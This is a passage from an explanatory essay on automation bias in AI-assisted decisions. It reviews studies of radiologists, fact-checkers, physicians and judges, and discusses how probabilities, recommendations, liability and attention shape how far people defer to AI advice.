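The more experienced pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study also gave the AI's estimates less weight. But experience made no difference in the heart-sound experiment. Only 11 of its 48 participants were experienced doctors, and they came from many specialties, so some may not have been used to listening to recorded heart sounds.

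### Is following wrong advice a bias?

People who benefit from an AI's advice will usually follow some of its mistakes too, because they can't always tell which advice is wrong. An inexperienced radiologist may be right to defer more than an experienced one, since the AI is more likely to outperform her. So counting the mistakes people followed isn't enough to show that they were biased.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose a stricter standard. Researchers should blame bias for bad decisions only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. She would need to know:

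- which actions she can choose from
- which unknown state of the world the result depends on
- how good or bad each action would be in each state
- how likely each state is before she sees any evidence
- how the evidence, including the AI's output, is related to the state

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb start from a decision model with these parts. If any part is missing, two rational people could fill the gap differently and reach different decisions, and the researcher could not say which was wrong. Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies that claimed to find biased behaviour in AI-assisted decisions, and only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment.

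The heart-sound experiment does not pass, because what participants were told about the AI's accuracy was false. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, knows that she is right 80% of the time, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. She would expect to be right when the AI is wrong for 0.80 × 0.04 = 3.2% of sounds, and wrong when the AI is right for 0.20 × 0.96 = 19.2%. She should therefore expect the AI to be right in six out of seven disagreements, so following it is rational given the information she has.

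She did get some evidence that the 96% was false. On these figures, she should disagree with the AI about roughly two sounds in ten, but in the last ten trials, where the AI was always wrong, she would disagree whenever she was right, or about eight times. A rational person would eventually become suspicious, but it is hard to say how soon, because that depends on how sure she was of the 96% and of her own hearing. Some participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's classification, confidence in their first answers fell even though accuracy did not.

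The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment had less information. They knew nothing about the AI's accuracy, so each had to guess how much to trust its labels before seeing any patients. They could correct a bad guess only slowly from the outcomes, because with 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would often make the recovery rates differ by 10 or 15 percentage points. A physician who began with strong trust in the AI could reasonably have finished the experiment still thinking that the labels were informative.

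It is also unclear what counted as a good action. The paper describes the drug as free and without side effects. If so, a physician should have given the working drug to everyone, and withholding it from "less sensitive" patients was a mistake once she had seen how well it worked. With the useless drug, no pattern of treatment was better than any other, because giving it did no harm.

The estimates of the useless drug's effectiveness are harder to justify. The average physician left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug. Yet the average estimate of the drug's effectiveness for these patients was 47 out of 100. Some physicians may have reported how often patients recovered after taking the drug, rather than how much the drug had helped. For "highly sensitive" patients, the average estimate was close to 70 in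 both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. That would be a mistake about cause and effect, which people also make without AI.

Skitka's experiment comes much closer to meeting the standard, because her students could find the correct response to every event by checking a gauge they knew was reliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also mentions research in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice about chest X-rays even after being told the system was unreliable. Such results are better evidence of bias than frequent agreement with an AI that participants had good reason to trust.

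Even a real bias may have little to do with automation. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

Doctors at work often lack the information that Hullman and colleagues want experiments to provide. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, which makes it very hard to judge how often a system is right.

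## Does overlooking one's own prediction explain automation bias?

Some doctors who follow an AI's wrong advice would have been right without it. They had the evidence they needed but gave way to the machine, perhaps because they didn't realise that they already had an estimate of their own. This hypothesis has four steps:

1. A doctor has an estimate, such as that a patient probably does not have cancer.
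2. She does not recognise it as an estimate.
3. As a result, she cannot weigh it against the AI's.
4. She therefore either replaces it with the AI's estimate or counts the evidence that both estimates share twice.

### Replacing an estimate or counting evidence twice

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, so the odds that a patient has it are 1 to 99. The doctor finds something on examination that triples the odds to 3 to 99, a probability of 2.9%. An AI's output, taken alone, would quadruple the original odds to 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%.

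If the finding and the AI's output are independent pieces of evidence, the doctor should multiply the odds by both 3 and 4, which gives 12 to 99, or 10.8%. They are independent if, among patients who have the disease, those with the finding are just as likely as those without it to get that output from the AI, and the same is true among patients who don't have the disease. A doctor who adopts the AI's figure of 3.9% ignores her own finding.

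But the AI may already have used her finding, for example because a nurse typed it into the patient's record. Then the fourfold increase includes the doctor's threefold one, and everything else the AI used raised the odds by only a third (3 × 4/3 = 4). The right answer is 3.9%. If the doctor multiplies by 3 again, she counts her finding twice and gets 10.8%.

| What the doctor does | AI has not used her finding | AI has used her finding |
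|---|---|---|
| Adopts the AI's figure | 3.9% (too low) | 3.9% (correct) |
| Multiplies by 3 and by 4 | 10.8% (correct) | 10.8% (too high) |

With a decision threshold of 5%, either mistake would lead her to the wrong action.

Automation bias usually involves evidence that contradicts the machine. Suppose the doctor's finding instead divides the odds by three, and the AI has not used it. The odds should then be 1.33 to 99, a probability of 1.3%. If she adopts the AI's 3.9%, she will make a commission error by referring the patient under NICE's 3% threshold, although her own finding was a good reason not to.

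The hypothesis is hard to refute because it allows for mistakes in opposite directions. Whether a doctor's answer was too low or too high, someone could say afterwards that she had overlooked her own estimate. A testable version would have to specify when she makes each mistake. This is only a guess, but she might drop a vague impression that the patient looks well and count a definite finding, such as a lump, twice.

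### Can people use an estimate they haven't noticed?

A doctor who has examined a patient probably has at least a rough idea of what is wrong. But a radiologist who sees the AI's answer before she looks at the scan may never form a prediction of her own, in which case she has none to overlook. The evidence that people overlook the predictions they do make is indirect, both in medicine and outside it.

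People also probably don't need to notice an estimate before they can use it. A doctor who feels uneasy about a child may ignore a low risk score without being able to say why. Her unease affects her decision even though she has never thought of it as a prediction.

Overlooking her estimate might even make her trust the AI less. Suppose she mistakes her estimate for an observation, and thinks "this rash is harmless" rather than "this rash is probably harmless". She sees no uncertainty for the AI to reduce, so if it gives a 20% chance of something serious, she may conclude that it is wrong. That would be the opposite of automation bias, and the hypothesis gives no clear reason to expect one result over the other.

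### How 227 radiologists used an AI's probabilities

The most detailed evidence on how doctors combine their own estimates with an AI's comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023; working paper revised November 2025). In its experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospital. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's clinical history, some with an AI's predictions, and some with both.

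The AI had learned from about 224,000 labelled X-rays and used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several abnormalities. The radiologists moved a slider to show how likely they thought each abnormality was, and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad categories: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

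Most of the radiologists (159) never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read 60 patients' cases in all four ways, in sessions at least two weeks apart, and 35 read 50 patients' cases first without the AI and then with it. These repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's view of the same patient. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

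The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its predictions, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI helped radiologists when it gave a probability close to zero, but made them less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. It also helped those who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, who were usually right.

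To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their odds:

revised odds = (AI's factor)^b × (own odds)^d

The AI's factor is the number by which its output should multiply the odds, such as the 4 in the earlier example. Someone who used all the information perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would work out the factor after allowing for any overlap with what she already knew. The researchers define automation bias as b being larger than d, and automation neglect as b being smaller than d. This definition concerns the weight people give an AI across all cases, including those where it is right.

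The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.87. The low b means that the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. An output that should quadruple the odds raises them by only 43%, because 4^0.26 is about 1.43.

In the same model, radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Versions of the model in which radiologists accounted for this overlap fitted the data much worse.

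The two errors can partly cancel out. In the earlier example, the doctor's finding put the odds at 3 to 99. If we round d up to 1, she would raise those odds by 43%, which gives a probability of 4.2%. That is much too low if the AI has not used her finding, but close to the correct 3.9% if it has.

At other times, ignoring the overlap moves a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality has a base rate of 10%, and a radiologist thinks a shadow on the X-ray makes it 60% likely. The AI, using the same X-ray, gives 30%. If it reads X-rays at least as well as she does and she knows nothing else about the patient, she should lower her estimate. But 30% is three times the base rate, so if she treats it as fresh evidence, she will take it as support for an abnormality. With the weights above, she would raise her estimate to about 68%.

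Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 21.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap produces a change in the opposite direction from the correct one. In those readings, seeing the AI's output increased the average error by 4.3 percentage points. In another 24.7%, where under their theory the AI should have helped, the error fell by 11.1 points. In the rest, where the theory gave no firm prediction, it rose by 3.3 points. Weighted by how common each group was, these changes average almost exactly zero.

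This is hard to reconcile with simple deference. The radiologists relied mostly on their own estimates, whereas a radiologist who deferred to the AI would have given her own almost no weight. Most of the 227 would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's estimates.

The participants counted shared evidence twice, as the hypothesis predicts. But the researchers asked them for a probability every time, so overlooking their own predictions can't have been the cause. People evidently make this mistake even when they know they are estimating, so finding it in a doctor's decisions would not show that she had overlooked her prediction.

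The experiment doesn't refute the hypothesis either, for the same reason. Radiologists who never had to state a probability might have deferred more. The researchers also did not register the model in advance, and they don't claim to know whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a false idea of what the AI was doing.

People who give an AI too little weight can still follow its mistakes. Judging by their recommendations, the radiologists typically considered a missed abnormality twice as bad as a needless follow-up, which implies that they would recommend a follow-up when they put the risk above about 33%. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk at 25%, and the AI's output wrongly implies that the odds are five times higher. If she gave the AI full weight, she would raise her estimate to 62.5%. With a weight of 0.26, she would raise it to only about 34%, but she would still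 recommend a needless follow-up. An experiment that counted only cases like this would make her look too trusting.

### Overconfidence among fact-checkers

Ordinary people checking facts also gave an AI too little weight, but apparently for a different reason. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, based on the output of GPT-4o, a language model. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true. Participants could also look things up.

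They judged 73.5% of statements correctly, while the AI alone would have got 73.3%. They did better than the AI when it was uncertain, but when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by copying it.

The researchers then used a second experiment, in which some statements came without the AI's probability, to separate two possible causes. People might underestimate how informative the AI is, or they might overestimate how informative their own information is. Nearly all of the problem came from overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants in the first experiment rated as certainly false, 29% were true.

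Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggests in an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that radiologists differ because they have learned from years of reading X-rays how far to trust their own judgment, but have not learned how far to trust the AI.

The fact-checkers, like the radiologists, gave their answers as probabilities on a slider, so they may have known they were making predictions and still been too sure of them. Their overconfidence resembles that of the doctor who thinks "this rash is harmless", but she treats her answer as a fact, which leaves no room for the AI to change it.

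### Deferring to a system that is usually right

If people follow an AI because it is usually right, they should rely on it more when they know it is accurate, and less when they are good at the task themselves. The idea that they overlook their own estimates does not predict either pattern.

If overlooking one's own prediction causes automation bias, we might expect experienced doctors to follow wrong advice more often than beginners. They probably rely more on automatic pattern recognition, so they may be less likely to notice that they are making a prediction. But in most of the experiments that compared the two groups, experienced doctors followed wrong advice less often. This evidence isn't decisive because they also make better predictions, which could outweigh any tendency to overlook them.

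Sensible deference explains some results well, including those of the heart-sound experiment, where the researchers had overstated the AI's accuracy.

Overlooking one's own prediction explains the 227 radiologists' behaviour less well. They had read about the AI's performance and seen its output for 50 example patients, and only 16% said in a survey at the end that they thought it was inaccurate, so they had reason to defer more than they did. The AI's uncertain predictions also should not have made their performance worse on average, because someone who uses information correctly can always ignore what doesn't help.

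Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that researchers often blame complacency for mistakes that may come from complex reasoning under uncertainty. For example, suppose software that checks mammograms for suspicious areas flags something on 90% of scans with cancer and 20% of scans without. When it flags nothing, the odds of cancer fall to an eighth of what they were (10% divided by 80%). A reader who takes this into account will dismiss some borderline shadows that she would otherwise have reported, so she will miss more of the cancers that the software failed to flag, however carefully she looks.

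### Fear of being blamed for disagreeing

A doctor may also follow an AI because she is afraid of what will happen if she doesn't. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, just over 56% sided with the person suing when the lawsuit did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI had missed the bleed too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

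Jurors were harsher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that 72.9% then sided against the radiologist over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the cancer. Jurors who knew how often the AI was wrong were more lenient. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, some learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms.

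These results could give a doctor a reason to follow an AI even when she is sure it is wrong. For the man with the changed bowel habit, a benefit-to-harm ratio of 32 gave a referral threshold of about 3%. Suppose an AI's warning is on file, and the risk of a lawsuit makes a missed cancer 50% worse for the doctor. The ratio rises to 48 and the threshold falls to about 2%. If she puts the man's risk at 2.5%, she will now refer him, though her prediction has not changed.

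So liability affects the doctor's valuation, and it can influence her only if she notices that she and the AI disagree, which she won't if she has overlooked her own estimate. Also, if doctors follow an AI because they fear blame, they should follow it less when nobody keeps a record of its output. The hypothesis about unnoticed estimates does not predict this.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested this with six radiologists, one of whom they later excluded. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The first time, they read the X-rays without AI. In later sessions they also saw results from a fake AI, which wrongly called eight healthy patients abnormal and four patients with lung cancer normal. In some of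 these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another, that the results would be deleted.

| Type of mistake | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless follow-up after a wrong "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed cancer after a wrong "normal" | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

Keeping the AI's results on file made needless follow-ups more common, but most of the AI's influence remained when radiologists thought the results would be deleted. Wrong "abnormal" results raised the rate of needless follow-ups by 29 percentage points, to 80.5%, when the results were not kept, and by 35 points, to 86.0%, when they were. With five radiologists and eight healthy patients, the difference between those rates amounts to about two readings out of 40. The difference in missed cancers could have been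 due to chance.

The missed cancers are also hard to explain by fear of a lawsuit. A radiologist who is worried about being sued should be glad to order a scan when she suspects cancer, even if the AI's result is "normal". She would risk only a needless scan, whereas missing a cancer could put her in court. The AI's agreement would give her some protection if she missed it, but in the jury experiment it made only a small difference. Yet radiologists missed far more of these cancers after a wrong "normal" than they did without the AI.

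Bernstein and colleagues point out that nobody in their experiment faced a real lawsuit, so fear of blame may matter more in a hospital. Doctors do seem worried. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients.

Doctors' behaviour, though, depends on what they believe jurors would do. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow an AI's advice to give an unusual treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. A doctor who overestimates the risk might reject such advice for fear of being sued.

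### Limited attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention is central to both. They found that people become complacent when they are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. This happens to both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

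Inattention can explain mistakes that unnoticed estimates can't. Skitka's students and the pilots in the engine-fire experiment didn't have to predict anything about the flight, because they could have checked their instruments. So the experiments that gave automation bias its name mostly involved people failing to use information in front of them.

One could describe the students' behaviour as another kind of unnoticed prediction. A student who doesn't check a gauge is relying on the aid to alert her to any problem, and she may not realise that she is estimating its reliability. But this estimate is about the aid, so it doesn't compete with the aid's output the way a doctor's view of her patient does.

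If limited attention is the cause, people should make fewer mistakes when they have less to do, even if nobody mentions predictions. Bernstein's study of radiologists provides weak evidence for this. In one session, the fake AI drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it called an X-ray abnormal. Radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that it wrongly called normal, compared with 33.0% in the session without boxes that also kept the results on file. Those X-rays had no box in either session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved effort that the radiologists could spend searching the unmarked ones. However, the session with boxes always came last, and the difference is only two or three readings out of 20.

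Other evidence suggests that saving effort does not fully explain automation bias. The 227 radiologists took about 4% longer when they could see the AI's predictions, and the AI affected them similarly whether or not they could earn a bonus for accuracy. They had no other duties while reading the X-rays, though, so we can infer little from the experiment about a doctor who is also answering the phone.

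The fact-checkers did save effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it gave a probability of 50%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made the fact-checkers' own information only slightly less accurate. The fact-checkers' main problem was trusting that information too much.

### Testing the link directly

No published study seems to have tested whether people who overlook their own prediction defer more to an AI. The experiments with radiologists and fact-checkers could not test this because every participant had to state a probability.

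A direct test would have to measure whether doctors notice a prediction without making them put a number on it. Researchers could first ask family doctors whether various routine decisions, including referral for suspected cancer, require an estimate. Weeks later, the same doctors would decide whether to refer a series of patients, with help from an AI risk score that was sometimes wrong. Half would first read a reminder that referral depends on how likely they think cancer is, and the others would read an equally long reminder about something else, such as the patient's wishes.

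If overlooked predictions cause automation bias, the reminder about likelihood should make doctors follow fewer wrong scores. It should most help doctors who had said that referral required no estimate. If the cause is inattention, both reminders might help by slowing doctors down, and giving them fewer other tasks should also help. If doctors are deferring sensibly, they should respond mainly to information about how accurate the AI is. If they are afraid of blame, telling them that nobody will keep a record of the AI's score should help.

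The researchers would also have to count how often the reminder made doctors reject correct scores. A doctor who ignored the AI completely would never follow its mistakes, but she would not be using it well.

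## Does it matter whether the AI gives a probability or a recommendation?

Suppose software puts a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 2.5%. A doctor who sees that figure can compare it with her own threshold for referral, and she may refer him if she fears missing a cancer more than most doctors do. If the software displays only "no urgent referral", its designers have already compared the risk with a threshold they chose, which reflects their own judgement of how bad it is to miss a cancer. Without the figure, she can't tell whether she would have agreed with the recommendation.

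Giving a doctor a probability instead of a recommendation seems safer, because she still has to make the decision herself. But people may make less use of a good prediction when it comes without a recommendation, and a probability can also affect how they weigh the possible outcomes.

### The same advice in different words

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested two ways of wording the same advice. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the man's race and religion at random, so the same call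 could be about a white man for one participant and a Black Muslim man for another.

Some participants had no AI advice. Others saw advice from a language model, and the researchers had deliberately trained one version of the model to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. About half of those with advice saw recommendations, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have recommended calling the police, and no flag otherwise.

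Without advice, participants treated the men alike. With biased recommendations, the odds that a clinician called the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for one whose religion the summary didn't mention. With biased flags, neither difference was statistically significant.

Participants also followed recommendations much more than flags. The table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the model suggested it. A figure of 1 would mean the suggestion had no influence.

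| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Others, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Others, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

If a clinician would otherwise have called the police in 30% of such cases, a recommendation from the unbiased model would raise that to 54%, and a flag would raise it to 40%.

The flag and the recommendation carried the same information, because the flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended calling the police. The instructions also specified what to do about a risk of violence, so participants had little need to weigh the outcomes themselves. The difference must have come mainly from the wording.

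Flags protected people from bad advice largely because they had little effect on people's decisions. The non-clinicians hardly responded to the unbiased model's flags either, so they would have missed out on good advice too. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model unreasonable because it flagged so many calls.

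The evidence that flags prevent racial bias is weaker than the evidence that people follow flags less than recommendations. With biased flags, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.12 times as high for a Black man, but the data were compatible with a figure as high as 1.65. So flags might have caused as much bias as recommendations did.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared recommendations with probabilities in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They asked 257 Chinese medical students to choose the right drug from a list of five for each of 15 patients. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then revised their answers. Some saw one recommended drug, while others saw the model's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. The model's first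 choice was right for about 73% of the questions.

The table shows the average percentage that students gave to the right drug after seeing advice without any explanation:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |

Students relied on the AI less when it gave probabilities. This made them less accurate when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The gain in accuracy may not have come from the probabilities themselves, because students who saw them also saw the AI's second choice, which must sometimes have been the right drug when its first choice was wrong.

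### Leaving the answer out

Some systems only draw attention to a decision. Poulidis and colleagues studied this in chess, where a computer's recommended moves are extremely accurate. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, about 300 players from 55 countries played full games. In some games, the computer showed the best move at critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only marked those moments as critical (an "attention signal"). In the rest, players had no help.

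Players did better with either signal than with none. Action signals improved the move at the critical moment more than attention signals did. But after action signals, players made more mistakes on later moves and took longer to decide, while after attention signals they played later moves better.

The researchers think players who received the answer stopped putting in effort, and one player admitted to getting lazy. Copying the computer's moves may also have left players in positions they didn't understand. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that an optimal move is chosen on the assumption that optimal moves will follow, and a human player may not find them. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes an unfamiliar drug because software recommended it may not know what to do if the patient reacts badly.

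Attention signals, which only flag a critical moment, gave experts more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, which recommend what to do. Novices got less. This makes sense because knowing that a moment is critical helps only someone who can work out how to respond. Novices also follow wrong advice most often in many of the medical experiments, so the people who most need protection from wrong recommendations may also be the least able to manage without recommendations.

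### Recommendations and blame

Kentucky offered a rare chance to see what a recommendation adds when judges already have the prediction. An algorithm scored each defendant from 0 to 24 for the risk of rearrest or a missed court date, and judges learned whether the score was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

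Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the law took effect. A score of 13 counted as moderate and 14 as high, so two very similar defendants could fall on opposite sides of the line (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). Afterward, judges released about 50% more of the defendants just below the line without money bail. They treated defendants just above it much as before.

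Judges had the same information about risk throughout, so a change in their predictions can't easily explain this. Albright thinks the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if someone they released committed a crime. Suppose a judge considers a wrongful release three times as bad as setting bail needlessly. By the threshold formula, she should set bail when the risk is above 25%. If sharing the blame makes a wrongful release only twice as bad for her, her threshold rises to 33%.

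But the recommendation came from elected legislators, and judges may have followed it out of respect for them rather than to protect themselves. A software company's recommendation might have had less effect. Even the legislators' recommendation left judges a lot of freedom. In the months before the law, judges released 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that the recommendation raised that rate by 10 to 15 percentage points, so more than half still had to pay.

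Judges with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation. As a result, the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, although it was the same for both.

### Scores that change how people weigh risk

Even without a recommendation, a score may affect more than people's predictions. It draws attention to one possible outcome, and people may then give that outcome more weight.

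Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half considered defendants awaiting trial, and the others considered applicants for government home improvement loans. Within each half, about a quarter estimated risks, such as the chance that an applicant would fail to repay. The rest made decisions, such as whether to reject the application. Some people in each group saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, rounded to the nearest 10%, with no recommendation.

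Separate groups of participants estimated risks and made decisions, because asking the deciders about risk might have made them think about it more. The researchers assumed that the deciders' beliefs about risk matched the other group's average estimate.

In the loan task, seeing the algorithm's score lowered people's average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. People who thought the applicants were safer should have rejected fewer of them, but the rejection rate was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. In the researchers' simulation, rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if people had weighed risk the same way with the score as without it.

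We can use their statistical model to calculate the decision threshold, which is the risk at which the typical participant was as likely to reject an applicant as to approve him. It was about 69% without the score and about 52% with it. By the threshold formula, participants without the score acted as if rejecting a reliable applicant were 2.2 times as bad as lending to someone who would default, while those with the score acted as if the two mistakes were about equally bad.

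In the bail task, the threshold for detention stayed at about 45% when participants saw the score, but their decisions depended more strongly on risk. Each extra 10 percentage points of risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it. Participants released more low-risk defendants and detained more high-risk ones. In the simulation, this change widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

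Participants apparently did not notice that they were giving risk more weight. Those who saw scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not see them.

However, these results assume that the deciders held the same beliefs that the predictors reported. In the bail task, people without a score probably disagreed a lot about each defendant, so the average estimate was a poor measure of what any one person believed. People who had all seen the same score probably agreed more. Their decisions would then have followed the average estimate more closely even if their values had not changed.

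The loan result has a different problem. People who estimated the risk of default without help put it at 38.5% on average. People who only had to approve or reject applications may never have believed the risk was that high, just as doctors who give inflated probabilities in surveys may not act on them. If the deciders had assumed that most applicants would repay, the score would not have lowered their estimates much, and we wouldn't need a change in values to explain why they rejected as many people as before. Green and Chen had good reason not to ask the deciders what they believed, but as a result we can't tell whether they thought the risk was that high.

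Another experiment avoided this problem by giving everyone the same predictions in its final task. Online participants chose which of two homeless households should get a place in transitional housing, which offers a stable home and other support for an extended period. The other household would go to an emergency shelter. Participants saw whether each household's chance of becoming homeless again within two years was low, medium or high in each place. Someone could reasonably favour the household that would fare worse in a shelter or the one more likely to do well in the housing.

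Of 179 participants who received no instructions about whom to favour, 161 consistently favoured either households likely to do well or households in need. Among those 161, 12 of the 35 who had seen no predictions earlier in the session (34%) favoured households likely to do well, compared with 82 of the 126 who had seen some (65%). Random assignment determined who saw predictions, so the earlier predictions probably shifted some people's priorities away from need and towards good results.

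Predictions also helped people act on their priorities. In an earlier task with descriptions of the households but no predictions, participants who favoured good results and those who favoured need made similar choices, picking the household with the better predicted result about four times in ten. Among participants who had predictions as well as descriptions, those who favoured good results picked that household 6.8 times in ten on average, and those who favoured need picked it 2.7 times. The predictions therefore made people's choices more consistent, which is good for fairness if we are happy with the priorities behind them.

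These participants were not professional caseworkers, who may respond differently. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If scores change how caseworkers weigh risk, the effect may be limited to families with extreme scores.

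### What the score predicts

A doctor can use a risk score sensibly only if she knows what it predicts. Developers often train an AI to predict something easy to record rather than what the doctor wants to know.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) discusses AI that reads X-rays. Developers rarely know for certain what was wrong with each patient, so they usually train the AI on radiologists' reports. The AI learns to predict what a radiologist would report, including the mistakes. Radiologists may make as many as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg et al. know of no such AI whose developers have allowed for tiredness. Radiologists may also neglect base rates, or expect an abnormal scan after several normal ones.

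Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. Radiologists report it in 90 of those 100, but also in 180 of the 900 who don't have it. An AI that predicted these reports perfectly would give all 270 patients a score of 100%, though only a third of them have pneumonia. A doctor who took that score as the probability of disease would greatly overestimate it.

The reports may also contain a value judgment. A radiologist who is very worried about missing pneumonia might report it whenever she thinks it is at least 20% likely. An AI trained on her reports would learn her threshold along with her skill at reading X-rays. Its output would look like a pure prediction but reflect her view of which mistakes are worse.

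Other records cause similar problems. Albright mentions a healthcare algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients for extra help than equally sick white patients. Its developers had used healthcare spending as a measure of need, although Black patients had poorer access to care. A doctor who took the score as a measure of sickness would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

In Kentucky, a defendant could get a "high risk" label without any history of violence. The scoring system that McKay reproduces gave seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, two each for lacking a settled local address, having missed court before and having earlier convictions for minor offences, and one for having no verified means of support. That adds up to 14, enough for the label. Such a defendant might be quite likely to miss his court date but unlikely to hurt anyone, yet a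 judge could easily have read "high risk" as "dangerous". A judge who wanted to protect the public would need to know which risk was high.

People who haven't noticed their own prediction will find these mistakes hard to catch. A doctor who thinks she is only reading an X-ray, and doesn't realize she is estimating the chance of pneumonia, may not think to ask whether the AI is estimating the same thing.

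### Explanations

People might spot an AI's mistakes if it explained its answers. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure from real X-rays and case descriptions. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it included a heatmap to explain its answer.

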